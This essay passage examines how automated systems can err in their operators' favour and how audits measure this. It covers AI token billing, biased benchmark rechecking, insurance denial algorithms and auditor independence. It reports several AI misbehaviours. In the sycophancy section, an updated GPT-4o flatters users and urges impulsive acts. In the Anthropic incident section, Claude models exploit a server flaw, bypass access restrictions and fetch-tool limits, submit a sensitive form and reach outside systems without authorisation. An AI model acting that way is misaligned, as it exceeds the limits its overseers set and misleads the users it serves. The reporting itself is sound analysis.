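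A developer could also report the number of tokens accurately but make the model's reasoning longer. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) distinguishes overreporting the number of tokens from padding the reasoning with irrelevant or low-effort text. Padding is harder to classify because the bill is still correct if the tariff charges for every token the model writes. In that case, padding isn't a profitable error under the definition, although the customer pays more and the developer earns more.

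Competition limits both practices if customers compare the cost of a whole job. Suppose one developer charges $10 per million tokens and bills 3,000 tokens for a task, while another charges $8 and bills 4,500 for the same work. The second developer charges 20% less per token, but the task costs 20% more. Customers would notice this if they ran the task with both developers, even without knowing the cause, but not if they only compared price lists.

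All of these papers concern what a dishonest developer could do. The overcharges they report are simulated, and none of them shows that a company has cheated its customers. But customers can't tell an accurate meter from a faulty one, so a lack of complaints is very little evidence that the bills are right.

### Correcting only the answers marked wrong

Developers advertise new models partly by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, usually marked automatically. The marking makes mistakes in both directions. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks and marks 350 of a model's answers right and 150 wrong. If 10% of the marks in each group are mistaken, 35 wrong answers were marked right and 15 right answers were marked wrong.

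- The first report gives the model 350 out of 500, or 70%.
- In fact 35 of the 350 passes are wrong and 15 of the 150 failures are right, so the true score is 330, or 66%.
- If the developer rechecks only the failures, it finds the 15 right answers and raises the score to 365, or 73%.

All 15 corrections are valid, but they raise the score from four points too high to seven points too high. In general, if *P* wrong answers are marked right and *F* right answers are marked wrong, the first score is too high by *P* − *F* tasks, and checking only the failures leaves it too high by *P*. That check makes the score more accurate only if *F* is more than twice *P*. This becomes less likely as models improve, because fewer answers are marked wrong in the first place.

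Errors that favor a developer can go unnoticed even when nobody acts in bad faith. Engineers study failures to learn what the model can't do, but they have less reason to question a pass, much like the students who repeated a saliva test when the result was bad.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks taken from repairs to open-source software. A model solves a task if its code passes a set of tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%), and most of those flaws led the tests to reject working code. For example, one task's tests required a function name that the instructions never mentioned.

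OpenAI describes no similar review of the other 362 tasks, where a test too weak to catch a bad repair would have raised scores. The 59.4% figure can't be applied to those tasks, because flawed tests are one reason models fail. Taken alone, the audit would suggest that models were better programmers than their scores implied.

But OpenAI also checked all 500 tasks for contamination, meaning that a model saw the tasks or their solutions during training. It had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case its written reasoning mentioned a feature that the instructions did not require and linked that feature to a later release of the software.

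Suppose a model solves 400 of the 500 tasks, including 31 of the 82 flawed ones. Dropping the flawed tasks would raise its score from 80% to 88% (369 of 418). OpenAI could have published a corrected score like this, but it stopped reporting the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI deserves credit for that, though it probably had less to lose by then, because the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

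OpenAI recommended a replacement called SWE-Bench Pro. On its 731 public tasks, the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. This time it looked for flaws that could raise scores as well as flaws that could lower them, including tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass.

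An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them, and a researcher made the final judgment. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task. Weak tests were the engineers' most common label, applied to 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. No other type of flaw produced a larger gap between the two reviews, and weak tests are the type that raises scores. Both figures may be too low, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a task that every model passes because of a weak test leaves no such record.

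Customers don't pay for scores directly, so an inflated score makes money for the developer only if an accurate one would have led customers to spend less. The same is true of Facebook's estimates of how many people an ad could reach. An accurate score could plausibly have reduced spending, since buyers do compare scores, but they also compare prices and try the models on their own work. OpenAI's audits give good evidence that some scores were unreliable, but no evidence of how much money those scores brought in.

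A developer can also mislead with scores that are all correctly marked. Suppose it tests ten equally good versions of a model, and each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of two points. If it publishes only the best score, that score will be about three points too high on average. An auditor who rechecked the marks would find nothing wrong, so they would have to ask how many versions the developer tested.

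### An update that users liked

People may enjoy excessive praise, so they have less reason to object to it than to being overcharged. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes AI sycophancy as a pattern in which a model pursues human approval, especially through overly flattering or agreeable responses. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

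OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company thinks this happened. During part of the training, the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI's system rates them using several reward signals, and highly rated responses become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. Users' ratings probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

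OpenAI had three sources of evidence before the launch:

| Source | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Standard tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good results, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy |
| A trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the new version |
| Expert testers | Some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were more worried about its tone and style |

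OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the company did not ask the testers to look for it. It went with the users' ratings despite the testers' doubts, and later called this "the wrong call". A larger trial would not have helped, because if people prefer flattery, adding users measures that preference more precisely but doesn't show whether the flattery is good for them.

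The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. By comparison, the Australian government kept averaging incomes for nearly three years after newspapers explained the error.

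Part of the difference is that the flattery was easy to see and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode. Milder flattery could have lasted much longer. Thumbs-down clicks work like a complaint rate, and that rate may fall as the flattery gets worse.

The update doesn't clearly meet the definition of a profitable error. The definition requires a correct output to compare with, and no law or contract sets the right amount of praise. The closest standard is OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. The definition also requires a financial gain. If flattery kept 1% of 10 million subscribers from cancelling a $20 monthly plan for a year, it would bring in $24 million. OpenAI's fuller account lists usage patterns among the things its trials measure, but it gives no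 figures for use or subscriptions, which anyone would need to tell whether the flattery made money.

OpenAI's withdrawal of the update is evidence against the idea that developers keep whatever their users reward. The company also promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to block launches over problems such as deception or personality, even when user trials look good. Under that policy, a few testers' doubts could delay a product that customers like.

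### Failures that developers publish

Companies that preferred not to look for their own errors would hardly publish reports about them, yet AI developers do. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of unintended behaviour by its Claude models:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
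- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that it uses to fetch web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House but did not name the organisations publicly, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It judged the cases had minimal impact.

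None of these actions earned Anthropic money, so publishing the report risked embarrassment but gave up no income. In the search model, the actions are closer to the English speed cameras than to Robodebt, and the prospect of moderate harm from exposure can be enough to make an operator look for such errors. The report is good evidence that Anthropic examines what its models do, but weaker evidence of how it would treat a fault that raised its customers' bills.

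Preparing transcripts for an outside reviewer also helped Anthropic find an incident that its own search had missed. Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, because a misconfiguration connected it to the internet when it was supposed to be in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models had done, and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, staff found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

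### Outside review of a developer's own report

In May 2026, METR (2026) also reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report, on AI that automates research and development. METR then updated its review in anticipation of changes to the report, and published both versions of the review with an account of the differences.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic had Claude check the draft of its August 2026 *Risk Report* before publication. Claude had access to internal messages, documents and code, and Anthropic asked it whether the draft misrepresented, left out or over-redacted anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes and opened with a statement that the reviewer was a Claude model. Such a check is quick and can cover far more documents than a person could read in that time. But Anthropic both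 trained the reviewer and chose the question, so outsiders have reason to want another opinion.

METR gave its opinion in November. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and thought that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

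The understatement was small compared with the uncertainty. METR's best estimate for October was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR's staff. The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

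It is also unclear whether a lower or higher figure would have benefited Anthropic more. A lower figure kept the company further from its own warning level, but a higher one might have attracted investors, and Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Nobody received a wrong bill because of the report, so the case doesn't meet the definition of a profitable error. The mixed incentives also make it a poor test of whether developers favour answers that benefit them.

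Redactions make it harder for outsiders to check METR's review of Anthropic. METR had about 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information from what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and say where a redaction mattered, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

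Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, especially if faster AI development is the risk under review. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation but regrets that the analysis of possible bottlenecks to progress is missing. He reads METR as implying that its full case is stronger than the one it could publish, and he wants Congress to see the rest. Anthropic disclosed more than Baltimore, which kept its whole speed camera audit secret, including the error rate. Because Anthropic let METR publish its conclusion but withheld much of the evidence, readers can learn that the company's reported figure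 was too low but can't do the calculation themselves.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is another METR review, from about two weeks earlier. Its terms were different, and it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The later review had stronger formal protection and far deeper access, but redactions removed most of its best evidence. The number of redactions is therefore a bad measure of a review's independence, because a company has little to remove when reviewers see few secrets.

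## Measuring errors that nobody reports

Outsiders who want to know how often a system wrongly charges or refuses people usually have only complaints, appeals and refunds to go on. These don't give an error rate, because they count only people who knew that something was wrong, could afford to contest it and met the deadline. Many of the people Michigan accused of fraud, for example, never saw the letter that started the time limit.

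The people who contest a decision aren't typical either. They probably have stronger cases than people who don't, or a relative with time to make the phone calls for them. Hardly anyone appeals against a mistake in their own favour.

### The nH Predict lawsuits

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His Medicare Advantage insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, and his estate sued in November 2023.

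A class action against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, a program from its subsidiary naviHealth. The program predicts how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of six million others. UnitedHealth receives a fixed monthly payment, so it saves money on every day of care it refuses. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth let the predictions override doctors and knew that the program had a 90% error rate. They say it kept using the program because only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Barrows and Hagood's *Class Action Complaint* (2023) cites the same 0.2% figure against Humana, another insurer that used the program. UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that it does not use nH Predict to decide coverage and that the suit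 has no merit.

Suppose the plaintiffs' figures are right and the insurer issues 100,000 denials. Patients appeal 200 of them and win 180, so 90% of the appealed denials were wrong. Nobody has looked again at the other 99,800, so the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18% (only those 180) to 99.98% (all but the 20 upheld on appeal).

Neither figure is reliable. The 0.2% comes from a study by KFF, a health research organisation, of plans sold under the Affordable Care Act, which are a different kind of insurance. The plaintiffs state the 90% "upon information and belief", meaning that they think it is true but don't yet have the evidence. They may find it in the documents about nH Predict that a federal judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over in March 2026 (Zachary, 2026, *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct*). According to Potter, UnitedHealth and Humana were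 still defending their suits in late September, and Cigna was defending another over a different system.

Better figures now exist. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers requests for insurers to approve treatment in advance. The health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG) examined requests for nursing-home admission in June 2024. PALTmed (2026), an association for medical staff in nursing homes, summarises the results.

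| Source of the figures | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of all denials reversed on appeal | Denials never appealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lawsuits | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.8% |
| All Medicare Advantage requests, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 88.5% |
| Nursing-home admissions, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% | 82% |

Patients appeal far more often than the lawsuits suggest, but more than four in five denials still go unappealed. A successful appeal also doesn't always prove an error. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. An insurer may also find it cheaper to give in. UnitedHealth received 42% of the nursing-home appeals and granted 99.7% of them, according to Healthcare Dive. That rate could mean that the company wrongly refuses many patients, or that it grants appeals without reading them.

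### How far appeals mislead

The success rate of appeals depends on how many denials are wrong, but also on who appeals. Let *e* be the share of denials that are wrong and *r* the share of appeals that succeed. Let *t* be how many times likelier a wrongly refused patient is to appeal than a rightly refused one. If appeals always reach the right answer, then:

*r* / (1 − *r*) = *t* × *e* / (1 − *e*)

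A success rate of 90% is compatible with very different error rates:

| How many times likelier a wrongly refused patient is to appeal | Share of denials that are wrong |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 90% |
| 9 times | 50% |
| 27 times | 25% |
| 81 times | 10% |

The only way to choose between these rows is to examine denials that nobody appealed. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) did so for 15 of the largest insurers. OIG staff drew 500 denials at random from all those issued in the first week of June 2019, and 430 proved eligible. Experts in Medicare's rules read the files, and doctors judged whether the treatment was necessary in the 162 cases that needed a medical opinion. An estimated 13% of refusals to approve treatment were wrong because the request met Medicare's rules, as were an estimated 18% of refusals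 to pay for treatment that patients had already received.

Insurers reversed about 75% of the denials that people appealed between 2014 and 2016. Comparing that with the 13% error rate gives a *t* of about 20, although the years don't match. Using 75% as the error rate would have overstated it by a factor of nearly six. Counting only reversals would have understated it, because within three months insurers had reversed 3% of all their refusals to approve treatment, and about three-quarters of the wrong refusals still stood.

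### Drawing and judging a sample

A sound measurement has five steps:

1. List every decision the system made in a given period, including the cases it left alone. Draw at random from the flagged cases and, separately, from the others.
2. Give each case to someone who cannot see the system's answer and gains nothing from either result. Mix flagged and unflagged files, and take out scores and letters that would give the answer away.
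3. Before anyone opens a file, write down what counts as wrong and what happens to cases that nobody can decide.
4. Publish the share of flags that are wrong, with its margin of error, and the share of unflagged cases that the system should have flagged.
5. Stop the system if the share of wrong flags passes a level announced in advance.

Drawing separate samples of flagged and unflagged cases matters because flags are often rare. In the earlier example, the detector flagged 5,850 of 100,000 benefit claimants, so a sample of 400 from the whole list would include only about 23 flagged claimants. Sampling both groups also helps the operator by showing how much fraud it is missing.

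If *n* is the number of cases in the sample and *p* the share that are wrong, the usual margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If 40 of 400 sampled flags are wrong, the estimated error rate is 10%, plus or minus 3 points. A range calculated this way contains the true rate about 95 times in 100. Halving the margin takes a sample four times as large. The total number of decisions hardly affects the margin, so a sample of 400 is nearly as good for ten million tickets as for ten thousand.

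The formula fails when the sample contains no errors, since it gives a margin of zero. The auditor can instead ask how high the true share of errors could be without one turning up. If 1% of flags were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 without finding an error would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. So if a sample of 300 contains no errors, the true share is probably under 1%. In general, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the sample size.

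How an audit counts undecided cases can change its result a great deal. CMS (2026), the agency that runs Medicare, estimated that 7.05% of spending in the Children's Health Insurance Program was improper, but payments with insufficient documentation accounted for 56% of that. Without them the rate would be about 3%. Both figures are defensible, and an operator that chose between them after seeing the results would choose the one that suited it, so the simplest protection is to publish both.

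The margin of error also affects when to shut a system down. Suppose a city promises to switch off its cameras if more than 10% of tickets are wrong. If it does so only when the whole range lies above 10%, it benefits from a small sample. With eight wrong tickets in a sample of 50, the error rate would be 16%, but the range would run from about 6% to 26%, so the cameras would stay on. A better rule is to switch them off unless the whole range lies below 10%. An inconclusive result then counts against the city, which gives it a reason to pay for a larger sample. If 8% of its tickets were wrong, it would need to check about 700 tickets to show that it was under the limit.

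### Benefit Accuracy Measurement

US states have had to measure the accuracy of their unemployment payments in roughly this way for decades. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* explains the programme, which has data on paid claims from 1988 and on denied claims from 2001. The department's *UI Payment Integrity* confirms that federal regulation requires the programme.

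Every week, each state agency draws a random sample of the payments it made and the claims it denied. Over a year that comes to at least 480 payments, or 360 in the ten smallest states, and 150 of each of three kinds of denial:

- monetary denials, for people who had not earned enough beforehand
- separation denials, for people who lost their job in a way that disqualifies them, such as quitting without good cause
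- nonseparation denials, for reasons such as not looking for work.

Investigators then reconstruct each claim using information from the claimant, employers and others. For the 2024 reporting year, they completed reviews of 23,107 payments and 23,149 denials. Under the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025), the reports for each state give error rates with margins of error at the 95% confidence level.

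O'Rourke (2025), in *Workers Denied*, reports that between 9% and 19% of denials over the past ten years were improper. In 2023, 11% of monetary denials were improper nationally, compared with 26% in California and 35% in Georgia. Each state's sample was only about 140 cases, so the margin of error is roughly 8 points, but both states are clearly above the national rate. The investigators also record the causes of errors. In Georgia, incorrect records of past wages accounted for 98% of the errors in monetary denials, so the state knows what to fix.

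The programme falls short of the procedure above in several ways. Investigators start from the existing file, so they know what the agency decided. They work for the states, although the Department of Labor describes them as independent. In the 2024 year they did not interview the claimant in about half of the denied cases, compared with 19% of the paid ones. They check only the reason the agency gave. If the agency wrongly refused a woman for quitting her job, her case would count as an improper denial even if she had also earned too little to qualify.

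The official improper payment rate also leaves out denials. It adds overpayments to underpayments, both from the sample of paid claims, so it doesn't count the money owed to people who were wrongly refused and received no payment. The department publishes the share of denials that are improper, but not the value of the benefits wrongly denied. According to O'Rourke, a 1998 pilot study estimated this loss at over 3% of all regular state benefits. Legislators who look only at the official rate will therefore see what the state overpays more clearly than what it fails to pay.

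Michigan took part in the programme throughout the years it used its MiDAS fraud system, but the programme does not sample fraud findings separately, and the false accusations came to light through lawsuits and appeals. The programme did show that MiDAS had not solved the problem the state bought it for. In 2019, six years after the launch, 41% of Michigan's unemployment payments were improper, the highest rate in the country, according to Bridge Michigan. The next spring the state flagged 540,000 of 1.7 million claims for possible fraud. By July it had resolved 445,000 of them but had not disclosed how many were fraudulent. A random sample of 400 would have been enough to estimate the fraudulent share to within 5 percentage points.

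### Planted test cases

An auditor can also submit invented cases whose right answers are known. Some errors take only one such case to find. One invented claimant who had worked for half the year would have exposed Robodebt's averaging, because the system applied the same rule to everyone. An auditor could have tested the English motorway cameras and signs together by sending a car with its own speed recorder past a sign just after the limit changed, when the camera and the sign disagreed.

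Planted cases don't give an error rate, because the auditor chooses the mix of cases. If half of the invented claimants have irregular incomes and the system gets all of those wrong, that doesn't mean half of its real decisions are wrong. The cases also have to look ordinary, because an operator that recognised them could handle them more carefully, as Meta did with the searches that regulators ran.

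Planting cases also shows whether human reviewers simply agree with the machine. Suppose an auditor slips 100 flags known to be wrong into the reviewers' normal work, and the reviewers catch 30. If they overturn 6% of the system's own flags, the true share of wrong flags is probably nearer 20% (6% divided by 30%). This assumes that the real errors are as hard to spot as the planted ones and that reviewers never overturn a correct flag.

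The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case allege that naviHealth told its staff to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of the days that nH Predict projected, and that it disciplined and dismissed people who departed from the projections. If so, the staff had a strong reason to defer to the program, and their agreement with it is no evidence that it was right. An audit can address this by hiding the program's prediction from reviewers, but that doesn't help in everyday work, where the staff's job is to respond to the prediction.

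### Trial periods

Before a new system charges anyone, its operator can run it for a few months without sending bills and have people decide a sample of the same cases. Errors found during the trial require no refunds because the operator has collected nothing yet. The operator may still have to give up money it had forecast, as Australia's government would have done, but it learns this before spending the money.

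Old cases can also help measure errors. Australia's Department of Human Services could have run income averaging on a few hundred files that its staff had already reviewed by hand, and compared the resulting debts with the ones staff had found. These were the most suspicious files, so the comparison would have understated the system's error rate, but it would probably still have revealed false debts.

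A trial is useful only if it resembles the system the operator later runs. HMRC's Child Benefit pilot had experienced staff and an earlier check of the records, so it measured a better system than the one HMRC launched. Operators also change their software after a trial. The fault in the English cameras and the double charges in Colorado Springs both came with upgrades, so an operator needs a new trial after each substantial update. Because nobody receives a bill during a trial, it can't show how many people would miss a letter or fail to find an old payslip.

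### Cost, doubtful answers and rare errors

Careful reviews are expensive. The highest estimate for Baltimore's secret audit is about $280 a ticket, and at that rate a sample of 400 would cost $112,000. That is 0.4% of the $28 million that the city's cameras were billing each year, but a town that issues 2,000 tickets a year would need almost as large a sample. Small operators could share an audit if they use the same system, or accept a wider margin of error. Ten errors in a sample of 100 gives an error rate of 10%, plus or minus 6 points, which is enough to disprove a claimed rate of 0.25%.

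In some fields, experts disagree about the right answer. To handle this, HHS OIG sent difficult medical cases to a panel of three doctors. It convened the panel whenever the first doctor thought the treatment was necessary, but otherwise only when that doctor wanted a second opinion. The panel therefore reviewed every finding against the insurer but skipped many in its favor, which probably made the 13% a little too low. Sending the panel a random selection of both kinds of findings would have been fairer.

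Reviewers' own mistakes can also push the result up. If a system is wrong 1% of the time and reviewers are wrong 5% of the time, they will report an error rate of about 6%, mostly because of their own mistakes. An auditor can estimate this effect by giving some cases to two reviewers who don't confer and publishing how often they disagree. The problem is small where errors are common, as in Michigan, but ordinary reviewers can't confirm an operator's claim that its system is nearly perfect.

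Samples are also poor at finding rare errors. The known fault in the English cameras affected about one activation in 2,300, so a sample of 300 would have missed it almost nine times in ten. An auditor would have needed about 6,800 activations for a 95% chance of including at least one faulty one, and would still have had to notice that the sign and the camera disagreed. Complaints can't be used to measure an error rate, but a driver with dashcam footage can point to a fault that no affordable sample would find.

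Finding the cause of one error in a sample can reveal a much larger problem than the sample alone suggests. HHS OIG's sample of denials included a $108 claim for physical therapy. The insurer's software had picked the wrong taxpayer number for the clinic, so the clinic appeared to be outside the insurer's network. When the insurer investigated, it found that the same fault might have affected 163 other claims.

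## Who chooses and pays the auditor

A sound sample needs reviewers who gain nothing from finding an error or from finding none. Similarly, judges should not decide cases in which they have money at stake. An auditor hired by the operator has money at stake, because it may lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. US courts have had to decide how much money, and in whose hands, makes a decision unfair, and their answers bear on software that issues fines as well as on the people who check it.

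### The mayors' courts

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927) concerned the mayor's court in North College Hill, a village of 1,104 people near Cincinnati. During Prohibition, Ohio allowed village mayors to try alcohol cases from anywhere in their county without a jury, and the village kept about half of the fines. In under eight months of 1923, the mayor's court took in more than $20,000, of which the village kept about $11,000. Detectives and deputy marshals earned 15% of the fines in their cases. The mayor earned about $100 a month from defendants he convicted, on top of his salary.

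Ohio argued that the mayor's fee was the same for any size of fine and that he had fined Tumey the minimum, $100. The Court still reversed the conviction, objecting both to the fees and to the mayor's responsibility for the village's finances. When a majority of the voters petitioned against the system, he had answered that he would keep the court going if the village needed the money. Tumey did not have to prove that he was innocent or that the mayor had given in to temptation.

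The following year, in *Dugan v. Ohio*, the Court upheld a conviction by the mayor of Xenia, whose salary didn't depend on convictions and who did not run the city's finances.

In *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a mayor could not be an impartial judge in traffic cases because he was responsible for the village's finances and his court supplied a substantial part of its income. He took no fee himself from the fines he imposed. The defendant could have had a new trial in another court, but the justices said this did not matter because he was entitled to an impartial judge the first time.

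In *Marshall v. Jerrico* (1980), the US Supreme Court reached the opposite result. The Labor Department had penalised a restaurant company for breaking child labour rules, and the office that imposed the penalties could keep the money to cover its costs. The Court allowed this because the officials were acting as prosecutors, and an employer who objected got a fresh hearing before an independent judge. The penalties came to less than 1% of the office's budget, and no official's pay depended on them. But the Court warned that a prosecutor's financial interest could raise constitutional problems in other cases.

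### Software as prosecutor or judge

If a fraud detector or a speed camera system counts as a prosecutor, the operator can probably keep the money as long as the accused can get a fair hearing. If it counts as a judge, *Ward* suggests that a later hearing does not make up for the operator's financial interest.

Formally, most of these systems only make accusations. A driver who gets a speeding ticket, for example, can ask for a trial. But many people pay without contesting, and then nobody else decides the case. Michigan's fraud findings went further, because a claimant who missed the 30-day deadline could no longer get a hearing on whether the finding was right, as Kohl explains.

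A system may not count as a judge merely because its findings become final when nobody objects, since the child labour penalties in *Jerrico* also became final if the employer did not object within 15 days. The more important differences are that Jerrico received its notice and could afford lawyers, and that the office imposing the penalties hardly needed the money. Michigan sent findings to old addresses, and its penalty fund grew more than twentyfold.

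The person who sets a program's threshold and decides whether to check its results may be responsible for a budget, as the mayors were. A court that looked only at the program would miss this incentive, because a program can't be tempted by money.

Courts have mostly decided the Michigan cases on grounds other than profit. In 2022 the state's supreme court allowed falsely accused claimants to seek damages for the seizure of their money, but they had argued about missing notices and hearings, not about who kept the penalties. Rulings on profit itself are mixed. In 2018 a federal judge held that Albuquerque's vehicle seizure programme had an unconstitutional incentive to seize cars, because it could spend the proceeds. In 2022 a federal appeals court upheld the ticketing system of Doraville, Georgia. The city relied heavily on fines, but its judge did not manage its money.

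Atuahene's stategraft fits Michigan's case more easily than these precedents do, because it covers unlawful taking whether or not anyone acted as a judge. But it applies only after officials have broken the law. The rule in *Tumey* can be applied earlier, because a dangerous arrangement is enough to violate it. It is therefore the more useful model for audits, since outsiders can see who pays the auditor long before they can show that a report is false.

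Kohl also notes that federal guidance now stops states from making these unemployment decisions without human review. But the reviewer still works for the agency that collects the debt, and the guidance doesn't specify who should check the reviewers.

### Factories that hire their own auditors

The strongest experiment on how auditors are paid took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, many polluting plants there have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year and reports to the state's pollution regulator. An audit firm may serve a plant for at most three years in a row and can lose its licence for a false report. But plants typically paid about $480 for an audit that could cost $800 to do properly, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

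Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, divided 473 plants at random into two groups for 2009 and 2010. In the control group, 240 plants went on choosing and paying their auditors. For the other 233, the researchers and the regulator changed the terms:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
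- The auditor received a fixed fee of about $900 from a common pool.
- Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' readings earned more.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took measurements at a sample of control plants, without telling the auditors in advance. In the control group, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit for smoke and dust, but the colleges found 59% of them above it. Most of the auditors' figures were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

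| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Smoke and dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |

Assigned auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit, but false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both groups, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when working on the new terms, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

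Plants with assigned auditors also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than the control group's. For one common measure of water pollution, that would be about 43 milligrams per litre, when the legal limit is 30 and plants averaged about 190. Nearly all the reduction was in water pollution. Part of the difference comes from a few control plants with extremely high readings, and capping those readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

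The number of plants meeting the legal limits barely rose, because the plants that cut their pollution were the dirtiest ones and stayed over the limit. This matches how the regulator punished plants. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases when a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when it was only slightly over. An honest report seems to have changed a plant's behaviour only if the regulator was likely to act on it.

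### Which parts of the reform worked

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much each one contributed. There is weaker evidence about the accuracy payments and the checks on readings. The pollution that auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy payments began. Audit firms that recently had a reading checked also reported more accurately at control plants, perhaps because they realised that checks could happen there too. Nobody tested random assignment or the fixed fee separately.

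The changes probably depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, they could look for a lenient firm even with random checks. Without checks, an auditor could collect a higher fee and do no work. An assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring will be tempted to invent the readings.

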